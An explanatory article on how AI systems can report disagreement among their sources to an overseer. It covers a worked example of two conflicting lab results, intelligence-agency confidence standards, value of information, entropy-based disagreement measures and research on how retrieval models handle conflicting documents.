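# How AI Systems Should Report Disagreement Among Their Sources

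## What it means for sources to disagree

AI systems often answer questions using outside sources, such as web pages, laboratory reports, sensor readings, expert opinions and the output of other AI models. These sources frequently conflict. A system can merge them into one answer with one confidence number, or it can report where they differ and why. Statisticians, AI researchers and intelligence agencies have all worked on this choice. Intelligence analysts had to report on conflicting evidence long before language models existed.

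Suppose two laboratories test a batch of food for contamination. Lab A puts the chance of contamination at 0.9 and Lab B puts it at 0.1. An AI system reads both reports and averages the two figures to get 0.5. If both labs had arrived at 0.5, the average would also be 0.5. And if nobody had tested the batch, a system that still had to produce a number could only guess evenly between "contaminated" and "clean", which also gives 0.5.

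| Case | Lab A | Lab B | System's number | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The labs disagree |
| Even-chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The labs agree that the chance is even |
| Untested | no test | no test | 0.5 | Nobody has any evidence |

The labs are *sources*. A source is anything whose report the system uses, such as a document, a sensor, an expert, an agency or another model. It can also be the language model that writes the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) counts the model's own knowledge as a source, because what the model learned in training can contradict the pages it fetches.

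*Disagreement* means that sources make claims that cannot all be true, or give clearly different probabilities for the same claim. Two flat statements, "the batch is contaminated" and "the batch is clean", meet the first half of that definition. The labs' numbers meet the second half. Neither 0.9 nor 0.1 rules out a contaminated batch, but nobody can hold both numbers for the same batch at the same time. (Some apparent disagreements turn out to be two answers to two different questions.)

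*Imprecision* differs from disagreement because the sources agree, but only on a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with an urn that holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Everyone who reads that description should agree that the chance of drawing a blue marble is between 0 and 2/3, and nobody can narrow it further without looking inside.

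*Ignorance* means that there is little or no evidence either way. The encyclopedia separates the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it leans), and points out that evidence can be balanced either because there is not enough of it, as with an untested question, or because different pieces favour different hypotheses. When sources are split in this second way, there is substantial evidence on each side.

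The *overseer* is the person who must act on the system's report or approve what it proposes. Here, that might be the quality manager who decides whether the batch ships. The 0.5 is a *confidence score*, a single number or word for how sure the system is of its answer. The manager sees the same score in all three cases and may make a worse decision because they don't know which case produced it.

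### Likelihood and confidence

An obvious fix is to add a second rating for the quality of the evidence. US intelligence agencies have done this for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets their common rules, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Analysts rate likelihood on a seven-band scale, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). A probability of 0.5 falls in the "roughly even chance" band (45 to 55%). Confidence concerns the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material.

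An analyst can hold the same probability estimate with high or low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* that an analyst should be highly confident that a tossed coin has one chance in two of landing heads. Their harder example, still an open question in the spring of 2012, is whether Syria's president Bashar al-Assad would lose power within the year. An analyst with a large body of good information pointing both ways might put the odds at roughly even with fairly high confidence. An analyst with very little information might also put them at even, but should report low confidence because the next piece of news could change the estimate dramatically.

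A new observation changes an estimate less when the estimate already rests on many observations. For example, a lab might estimate the chance that a new batch is contaminated from earlier batches off the same production line. If 50 of 100 earlier batches were contaminated, the estimate is 0.5, and one more contaminated batch raises it to 51/101, or about 0.505. If the lab has seen only two batches, one of them contaminated, the estimate is also 0.5, but one more contaminated batch raises it to 2/3.

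The even-chance case assumes that the labs have good grounds for writing 0.5, but the number alone doesn't show whether they do. Two labs might write 0.5 because long records show that half of all such batches are contaminated, which gives the manager solid information. They might also write it because their instruments failed, in which case they are reporting only that they don't know.

The split case fits the scheme badly. With dozens of independent tests on each side, Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning would allow high confidence in an even chance, since one more test would not shift the estimate much. With only two labs, one discovery (say, that Lab B's sample came from a different batch) could move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests confidence should be low. The manager cannot tell the split case from the even-chance case if the system reports "even chance, high confidence",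 or from the untested case if it reports "even chance, low confidence". A confidence rating is useful, but the manager won't know from it that the labs disagree unless the report also gives each lab's answer.

Even trained analysts have trouble keeping likelihood and confidence apart. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined the two separately in its front matter. But by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, its key judgements used the word "confidence" 19 times to convey probability. They never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same prediction. The estimate also called it "unlikely" that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. That could mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, based on reliable information or on speculation, and a policymaker might respond very differently to each.

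ODNI's 2015 rule forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". A research note from NIU, the US National Intelligence University, reports that senior readers asked confused questions when assessments combined the two. But before the rule, Friedman and Zeckhauser had recommended sentences that combined them, with a rough percentage, a confidence level and the reason for that level. Their versions seem clear enough, perhaps because they give the likelihood as a number and explain the basis for the confidence level.

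In AI research, the term "confidence score" can mislead, because the score is a statement of likelihood. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in the usual way: the system returns an answer and a score from 0 to 100%, and the score is good if it matches how often such answers turn out to be right. To measure the mismatch, the paper sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, giving fuller bins more weight. Suppose a system meets a thousand cases in which the labs are split, answers "contaminated, 50%" every time, and is right 500 times. It would get a perfect result on this measure without telling the manager that the labs disagreed.

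### Where a retrieval system can lose a disagreement

Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search component first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes built this way.

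Fetched documents often conflict, though estimates of how often vary a lot. Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries return contradicting paragraphs. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 25% for open-domain questions, even unambiguous ones. The rate surely depends on which questions people ask and what counts as a contradiction, so neither figure should be treated as a general constant. Even at the lower rate, a busy system encounters conflicting sources throughout the day.

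Information passes through four stages between the documents and the overseer, and a disagreement can be lost at any of them. The first is fetching. If the search returns Lab A's report and misses Lab B's, no later stage can recover the missing report. Fetching only part of a document causes a subtler problem. Cattan and colleagues found that the short snippets in Google's search results often leave out the context a reader needs to sort out a conflict. Snippets for the question "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars, which a system could not have known from the snippets alone.

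The ordinary pipeline, as *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes it, then joins the fetched passages into one prompt and asks the model to synthesise an answer, without telling it to keep the sources apart. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues give an example from September 2025, when they asked the answer engine Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It fetched several reliable documents with differing views and replied, "Yes, it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated." The disagreement was mild, since general advice and a list of medical exceptions can both be sound, but the summary left out the exceptions, which a reader with a severe allergy would need.

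A model can misstate its confidence even when it has every passage in view. In a controlled test, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave models one passage that supported the correct answer, then added two that supported a wrong one. A person would normally become less sure, but the models tended to commit to one answer and state about the same confidence as before. Their accuracy fell, so their calibration error rose, by 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 35.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence, as though any extra text were evidence. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the study left out proprietary models, so the result shows that this failure happens but not how often it happens in the leading systems.

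The last place a disagreement can be lost is the display, meaning whatever reaches the overseer's screen. In May 2024 one search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and, in another answer, eating a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran explain that both answers accurately followed the fetched pages, but the pages were a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. By their account, the language model's own knowledge was more reliable than those pages, and the answers didn't show that the two conflicted. In a laboratory, a system may store 0.9 and 0.1 in its records but show the manager a dashboard that reads "0.5". This is probably the easiest loss to repair, because the system still has the information.

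### Three approaches to combining sources

Bayesian fusion, a method from statistics, starts with a probability assigned before any report arrives and revises it as evidence comes in. The new probability of X given evidence E is p(X and E) / p(E). To apply this to the labs, a system needs a model of how often each lab errs and whether the two tend to err together. It then computes a single pooled probability from both reports.

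Evidence theory, or Dempster-Shafer theory, grew out of Arthur Dempster's articles of the late 1960s, which gave upper and lower bounds instead of single probabilities. Glenn Shafer developed the idea into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls the underlying idea that a person might assign some portions of belief to individual hypotheses and other portions only to groups of them. In the untested case, a person can therefore assign all their belief to the group "contaminated or clean" without dividing it equally between the two.

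Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's hypotheses, evidence and assumptions visible to others. They come from intelligence work, and the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends them for dealing with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. One of the most widely taught is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in a 1999 book. The analyst draws up a table with hypotheses along one side and evidence along the other. Lab A's and Lab B's results each get their own entry, and the analyst has to mark which hypothesis each one counts against.

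## What a single confidence score hides from an overseer

Reporting more than one number takes more work for the system and more attention from the reader, so it should sometimes change what the quality manager does. To check whether it does, suppose shipping a contaminated batch costs 100 and holding back a clean one costs 40, while shipping a clean batch or holding back a contaminated one costs nothing. The manager can also pay 5 for an audit of the two labs' samples and instruments, which shows which lab's probability is right. The audit doesn't test the batch itself, so some risk remains.

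At a probability of 0.5, shipping the batch costs 50 on average (0.5 × 100) and holding it costs 20 (0.5 × 40). A manager who sees only the score should hold the batch.

Now suppose the manager knows that Lab A reported 0.9 and Lab B reported 0.1, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the audit supports Lab A, the manager holds the batch, at an average cost of 0.1 × 40 = 4. If it supports Lab B, the manager ships, at an average cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10. The expected cost is therefore 7, or 12 with the audit fee. This is well below the expected cost of 20 without an audit, so the manager should audit.

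If both labs reported 0.5, the manager would hold the batch at a cost of 20 whichever lab is right, so the audit would only add 5 to that cost.

| Case | Score | Ship now | Hold now | Audit first (with fee) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 12 | Audit |
| Even-chance | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 25 | Hold |

The untested case has no reports to audit, but a first test could be worth buying. If a reliable lab were equally likely to report 0.9 or 0.1, its test would also cut the expected cost from 20 to 7. The same score of 0.5 can therefore call for an audit, a test or neither.

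Decision theorists call the saving, before subtracting the audit fee, the *value of information*. The audit is worth 20 − 7 = 13 in the split case and nothing in the even-chance case. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this idea back at least to David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss.

With these costs, the audit is worth its cost whenever the manager's probability that Lab A is the one to trust is between about 6% and 81%, so the labs don't have to be equally credible.

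### When one number is enough

There is a good argument that the manager needs only the score. A person who knows the probabilities and the losses should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from this rule. If the only options are to ship or to hold, the expected loss of each depends only on the pooled probability. In the split case, the expected loss from shipping is 90 if Lab A is right and 10 if Lab B is right, which averages to 50. In the even-chance case, it is 50 whichever lab is right. A manager who reads both reports will therefore make the same choice as one who sees only the score.

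A single number also suits automated systems. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci mostly argue for richer reports in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), but they accept that a number is better when another program reads the output. With these costs, a program only has to hold every batch whose probability of contamination exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

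The argument is valid, but it assumes that the pooled probability is sound, which is hard to check. Good calibration doesn't show that it is sound, because a system that answers 0.5 every time can be perfectly calibrated. Relying on such a system can increase losses. Suppose the true probability of contamination is 0.9 for half of all batches and 0.1 for the other half. A manager who always sees 0.5 loses an average of 20 per batch, compared with 7 for a manager who sees the true probability.

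Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProbabilityBench* that this is difficult to detect with real data because each case has only one outcome, which doesn't reveal its probability. They built simulated cases, such as companies that might default on their debts, for which they could calculate the exact probability. They then scored 16 models on how close their estimates came to it. A food company doesn't have exact probabilities for its batches to check estimates against.

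The argument also assumes that the options are fixed, which doesn't hold for the audit. An overseer who could look further before deciding needs to know whether that would help.

A single score can also prevent an overseer from using information that the system lacks. Suppose the manager has just heard that Lab B's instrument is broken. If they can see which lab reported which number, they can discard Lab B's 0.1, rely on Lab A's 0.9 and hold the batch at an expected cost of 4, without paying for an audit. If Lab A's instrument is the broken one, they should ship, at an expected cost of 10. But a manager who sees only the average, 0.5, can't remove the broken lab's report from it, because 0.5 could have come from 0.9 and 0.1, from 0.7 and 0.3, or from two reports of 0.5. They would hold the batch whichever instrument was broken, and if it was Lab A's, holding would have an expected cost of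 36.

Finally, the overseer may be *ambiguity averse*, meaning they dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as many people do in experiments. One formal version of this attitude judges each option by its expected cost if the least favourable source is right. In the split case, holding the batch then counts as 36, because Lab B might be right, and auditing counts as 10 before the fee. A manager who follows this rule would pay up to 26 for the audit, twice as much as one who minimises the ordinary average. If the fee were 20, the cautious manager would audit and the other would hold. People can reasonably disagree about whether such caution is wise, but an overseer needs to see the range of the labs' answers to exercise it.

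### A second number for disagreement

With two labs, the system can simply print both figures. With fifty sources it needs a summary, and information theory offers one based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At 0.9 or 0.1 it is about 0.47 bits.

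To measure disagreement, the system first averages the sources' probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. This total is 1 bit in both the split case and the even-chance case, because the probabilities average 0.5 in both. The system then averages the entropies of the sources' individual probabilities. This average is 0.47 bits when the labs split, because each is fairly sure of its answer, and 1 bit when both report 0.5. Subtracting it from the total gives the part due to disagreement, which is 0.53 bits in the split case and 0 in the even-chance case.

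The 0.53 bits is also how much the manager can expect to learn about the batch from the audit, which would reduce their uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits whichever lab turned out to be right.

However, the number of bits doesn't measure how much the manager stands to lose. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that entropy is the lowest expected loss for someone who must announce a probability and faces a logarithmic penalty for being wrong. The manager faces different penalties. If the loss from holding a clean batch were only 5 instead of 40, the manager would hold the batch whichever lab was right, so the audit would be worthless even though the disagreement would still be 0.53 bits. A large figure is a reason to consider investigating, but the manager also has to consider the losses involved.

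### Ensembles of models

AI researchers use the same calculation on *ensembles*, groups of models that perform the same task. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists three standard uses: choosing which examples to label next, withholding doubtful answers and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Researchers usually call the average entropy within members *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and the disagreement between members *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the models' knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the difference with an ensemble in which every member is uncertain, as in the even-chance case, and another in which members confidently predict different answers, as in the split case.

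The method can miss errors that all the members share. If both labs use the same faulty test kit, they may agree perfectly, and the disagreement figure will be zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable error into a part that is visible as disagreement and disappears when the members' predictions are pooled, and a part that remains after pooling and is not visible as disagreement.

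Disagreement and shared error both shrink as models grow, but shared error shrinks faster. By the exponents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, making the models ten times larger reduces disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and shared error by roughly 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the error in larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models which share more of their training disagree less, so polling several lightly modified copies of one model is a weak check.

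*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a failure that fits the case of the two labs almost exactly. In its experiment, a hidden fact determines whether the chance of an event is 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data contains no clue about which. Learning the hidden fact would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty, just as the audit would. Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on this problem. The members' disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to about 0.0005 bits by the end, although the real uncertainty had not changed.

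The reason is that 0.5 is the best single answer to Young's problem, so every network learned to give it. Training in effect turned a split case into an even-chance case inside each model. This is a good reason for a system to calculate disagreement from the sources' own reports rather than from models that have already blended them.

Young also separates two kinds of missing knowledge. More data of the same kind would never reveal the hidden fact, but observations from a different place would, and in the simplest version of the problem, one is enough. The manager has a similar choice between repeating both labs' tests, which might only produce 0.9 and 0.1 again, and the audit, which is useful because it examines something new.

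### Criticism of the two kinds of uncertainty

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 question whether researchers can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty at all, especially in language models. One problem is that the definitions conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many plausible models are left.

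The two measurements can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark of image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that later work qualified this finding. In its own comparison, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained model but only 0.312 for a model trained from scratch, so the overlap seems to depend partly on how developers train the model.

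Language models add another difficulty, because many questions have several correct answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of naming a princess in the film *Frozen*, where both Elsa and Anna are right. If one model always answers "Elsa" and another always answers "Anna", they disagree completely, yet the average of their answers may match the true spread of answers.

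To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probability of each answer from how often Wikipedia mentions the relevant facts together. They then asked whether disagreement among three language models could identify the questions on which the models' probabilities were furthest off. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.85 to 0.87 on questions with a single answer. It scored 0.50 to 0.51 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.58 to 0.60 on another.

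Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard, since an answer can be correct without being popular, and the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. But the basic problem would remain with better models, because the formula can't distinguish disagreement over which correct answer to name from disagreement over the facts. A system can reduce the confusion by separately estimating how ambiguous a question is. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding such an estimate helped predict models' errors.

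The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear in conversation. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask the user a question or search for another document, so uncertainty that nobody could reduce given the conversation so far may disappear with the next reply. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the formula's disagreement term only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited new data would remove, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate, though people often read the term as that uncertainty itself.

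These criticisms apply more to the labels than to the arithmetic. The 0.53 bits correctly measures how far apart the labs' reports are when the manager trusts them equally. It doesn't show whether anyone can settle the disagreement, because that depends on whether there is an audit to buy. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a language model should explain which possibilities are competing, why it can't choose between them and what information would help. A manager would need this information to decide whether to pay for an audit.

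### What a model's own confidence measures

Many systems don't compare sources and instead take the confidence score from the language model that writes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two common ways to do this. The system can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, or it can read the model's *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer.

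A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a piece of text after a given prompt, not how likely the event described in the text is. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a fair coin. It answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of about 0.999. If a model writes that a batch has a "50%" chance of contamination, a token probability of 0.99 for "50%" means only that the model was almost sure to write that figure.

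The wording of the prompt also has a large effect on the confidence score. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of the same answers from five open models in different contexts. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context reversed which method looked better calibrated.

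A model's stated confidence contains real information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. This internal activity also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone. The model seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes writing it, and to use that evaluation when asked how sure it is.

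The evaluation can still be badly wrong. Kim and Kang found that when they supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. One of them, the small Gemma-3-4B, was right only 16% of the time, so leading models may do much better. On a multiple-choice test in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability in English, but clearly worse in African languages.

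A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers match, but a model that repeats the same mistake will look confident. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current methods measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether it is correct.

All three methods describe the model and its answer, not the sources, so none of them shows the manager whether the labs disagree.

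### The trouble with confidence levels

A second rating doesn't solve the problem if nobody agrees on what the rating means. US intelligence agencies learned this from their ratings of high, moderate and low confidence, which their common standards, first issued in 2007, never defined. NIU's 2019 research note on confidence levels, which ODNI released in 2024, covers the history.

Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. All gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be trying to deceive them. "Moderate confidence" could therefore mean mediocre sources in one report and a difficult question in another. In 2013 the confusion among senior readers led an official to issue the instruction that became the 2015 rule against combining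 likelihood and confidence. The agencies were still revising their guidance at the end of 2018.

The note also mentions that most reports seemed to default to "moderate," but it gives no count, so this may be only an impression. If it is right, readers learned very little from the rating because it almost never changed.

Even with clear definitions, the two ratings would not be fully independent, because near-certainty requires strong evidence. In the note's example of two imaginary countries, it is plausible to have moderate confidence in a judgement that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but it makes no sense to have low confidence in a judgement that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade.

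The entropy calculation has a similar constraint, because disagreement can never exceed total entropy. If the sources' average probability is 0.95, total entropy is only 0.29 bits, so measured disagreement must also be small. A second number is most informative when the first is near the middle of the scale, as it is for the manager's batch.

The note set out four options for its readers to choose from: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

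## Checking whether the sources really disagree

Before the quality manager pays for an audit, the system should check whether the two labs contradict each other. Lab B might have tested a different batch. Lab A might have taken its sample before the factory heat-treated the food, or someone might have typed 0.1 where the instrument read 0.9. Both labs might also have tested the same food on the same day and come to different conclusions. The manager has an open dispute to weigh only in that last case. If the labs tested different batches, the manager needs both results, each with the right batch number. If one result is out of date, they mainly need the newer one.

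### Five kinds of apparent conflict

Cattan and colleagues at Google Research and Bar-Ilan University built the CONFLICTS benchmark on the principle that the right response depends on why the sources differ. It has five categories, each with an expected response.

*No conflict* covers pages that give the same answer in different words or in more or less detail. Suppose a user asks when the Titanic set sail. One page gives "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and another just "April 1912". A third mentions 11 April, but only as the date the ship anchored off Ireland, which the user didn't ask about. The system should answer 10 April 1912 without expressing doubt.

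*Complementary information* means that the answers differ but one person could accept all of them. For example, public transport is faster than driving in some cities and slower in others, and the "biggest" airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area but Atlanta's by passengers. Differing results from two labs that tested different batches are also complementary. The system should combine such answers rather than present them as a debate.

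*Conflicting opinions or research outcomes* are incompatible answers to an unsettled question. For example, some pages report that intermittent fasting helps people with diabetes, while others advise them against it. In such cases, the system should say that the question is debated and summarise each side neutrally.

*Outdated information* causes conflicts when the answer has changed. The search results gave 35, 37 and 38 as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, and each figure may have been right when it was written. The system should use the latest figure and may mention the older ones.

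*Misinformation* means that at least one page is probably wrong. For example, one page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. The label covers honest mistakes like this one, even though the word suggests deceit. The expected response is to ignore the wrong page.

That last rule works for a question about television, but it is riskier for the batch of food. If the system decides that Lab B made a mistake and silently drops its report, the manager can't check the decision. When the stakes are high, the system should probably name the source it set aside and give its reason.

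The benchmark contains 458 queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled every query independently and settled their differences by discussion, and a third expert reviewed the result. Cattan and colleagues count complementary answers as conflicts, so 65% of the queries have a conflict by their definition, compared with 40% if complementary answers are excluded. Neither figure applies to ordinary searches, because the researchers picked queries from collections known to produce conflicts. The annotators found only five cases of misinformation, too few to support any conclusion about that category.

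### How well models recognise the category

Cattan and colleagues first gave five models the definitions and the search results and asked them to name the category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65.3% correct. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%.

They then checked whether models' written answers followed the expected response. The table shows the share of proper responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode under three prompts: an ordinary one, one that made it name the category before answering, and one that supplied the correct category. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges on 89 of 100 answers.

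| Category | Queries | Ordinary prompt | Names category first | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or wrong information | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model handled real disputes properly only about a third of the time. It typically failed by presenting only one viewpoint, or by presenting several but leaning strongly towards one. Naming the category first doubled its success rate.

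The extra step lowered the rate of proper responses to questions without a conflict from 78.4% to 74.7%. It was still clearly worthwhile on this benchmark, where the system handled about 43 more disputes properly and 6 more questions without a conflict badly. But the rate of proper responses rose ten times as much for disputes as it fell for questions without a conflict, so the step only breaks even if there is at least one dispute for every ten questions without a conflict. If 25% of questions have a conflict, as Liu, Ning and colleagues reported in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, the other 75% don't, and disputes would have to make up about 7.5% of all questions. A general search engine might not reach that share. However, hiding a dispute from the quality manager does more harm than hedging on a plain fact, so counting the two errors equally probably undervalues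 the step.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones do somewhat better. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the queries. The model named the right category for 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the full set, the paper's rerun of the older model scored 60.7%, not the published 65.3%, perhaps because Google had changed the hosted model. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%.

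A model that names the wrong category three times in ten can label a real dispute as misinformation, which hides one side. It can also label a mistake as a conflict of opinion, which creates *false balance* by making a weakly supported view look as strong as a well supported one.

Khatri and colleagues also tested eleven *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The best of them reached 67.0% at about a twentieth of the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which makes it affordable to check every query. One decision model had particular trouble telling disputes from complementary answers. When the researchers asked it whether all the answers could be correct, it gave an average probability of 0.81 for complementary cases and 0.69 for disputes. When they used that question to sort the queries, the model labeled 89 of 102 disputes as complementary.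 It separated the two groups better when asked instead whether the topic was contested.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a different procedure for each kind of conflict. The system also did worst on disputes, answering correctly in 60.4% of cases with conflicting opinions, compared with 73.8% for factual conflicts and 72.1% for conflicts over time.

The five categories may not be enough. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds *inferential* conflicts, in which one source reaches a different conclusion through a faulty step in its reasoning. In some of its examples, two chains of reasoning about the same patient end in different diagnoses, and clinicians have marked only one as correct. Of the seven models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 44.3%. The two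 labs could differ in this way if they had the same readings and one misapplied a formula. Someone would then have to check the working, because a newer document or a better search would not help the manager.

### When ten pages are one source

The system also has to work out how many independent sources it has. Suppose Lab B issues a press release and ten news sites copy it, while Lab A's result appears on a single page. The system fetches eleven documents, ten reporting 0.1 and one reporting 0.9, but they come from only two labs.

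If the system averages the pages, it gets (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 11, or about 0.17. That is below the manager's threshold of about 0.29, so they would ship the batch. But the copied pages add no new evidence about the food. If the labs are equally credible, the probability is still 0.5, which is far too high to ship.

The error is far larger if the system treats every page as independent evidence. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 0.1 to odds of 1 to 9. A system that starts from even odds and assumes independence multiplies the odds from each page. One page from each lab gives 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a probability of 0.5. Every further copy of Lab B's release divides the odds by nine.

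| Pages repeating Lab B (against one for Lab A) | Average of the pages | Pages treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.000000003 |

The right answer is 0.5 in every row. Four pages from Lab B are enough to tip the decision towards shipping under averaging, or two under assumed independence. Analysts who list evidence by hand can make the same mistake when several items repeat one report.

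Sources can also be partly dependent. Two labs may buy the same test kit, or several reporters may interview the same expert. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n equally accurate measurements have errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 2. A third lab with a different kind of test would therefore tell the manager more than a dozen labs with the same kit.

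To find out how many sources stand behind a set of pages, a person or a system can trace the claim back:

1. Write down the exact claim, including what it is about and the date it refers to.
2. See whom each page credits, and follow the reference. Continue until you reach someone who made the measurement, saw the event or holds the original document.
3. If a page credits nobody, compare its wording with the other pages. Identical sentences suggest copying. Shared mistakes suggest it even more strongly, since two writers rarely make the same slip by chance.
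4. Compare publication dates. The earliest page isn't necessarily the origin, which may not be online, but it can't have copied from a later one.
5. Read the original and check that it supports what the copies claim. Conditions and error margins often disappear in rewriting.
6. Group the pages by origin and count each group once. If some pages have no traceable origin, keep them apart and don't assume that they are independent.

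The system should still keep a record of who repeated the claim. If a food agency reran Lab B's test before publishing the same figure, its page is new evidence, even if the text is nearly identical. A program that deletes near-duplicates would throw that evidence away.

### Conflicts that models pass over

A system must notice a conflict before it can sort it by cause. Kurfali (2026) calls it *conflict blindness* when a model receives incompatible evidence and returns a single answer without mentioning the conflict. Unlike a hallucinated answer, which nothing in the documents supports, this answer is supported by part of the evidence, so a reader who checks the citation will find that the source backs the answer.

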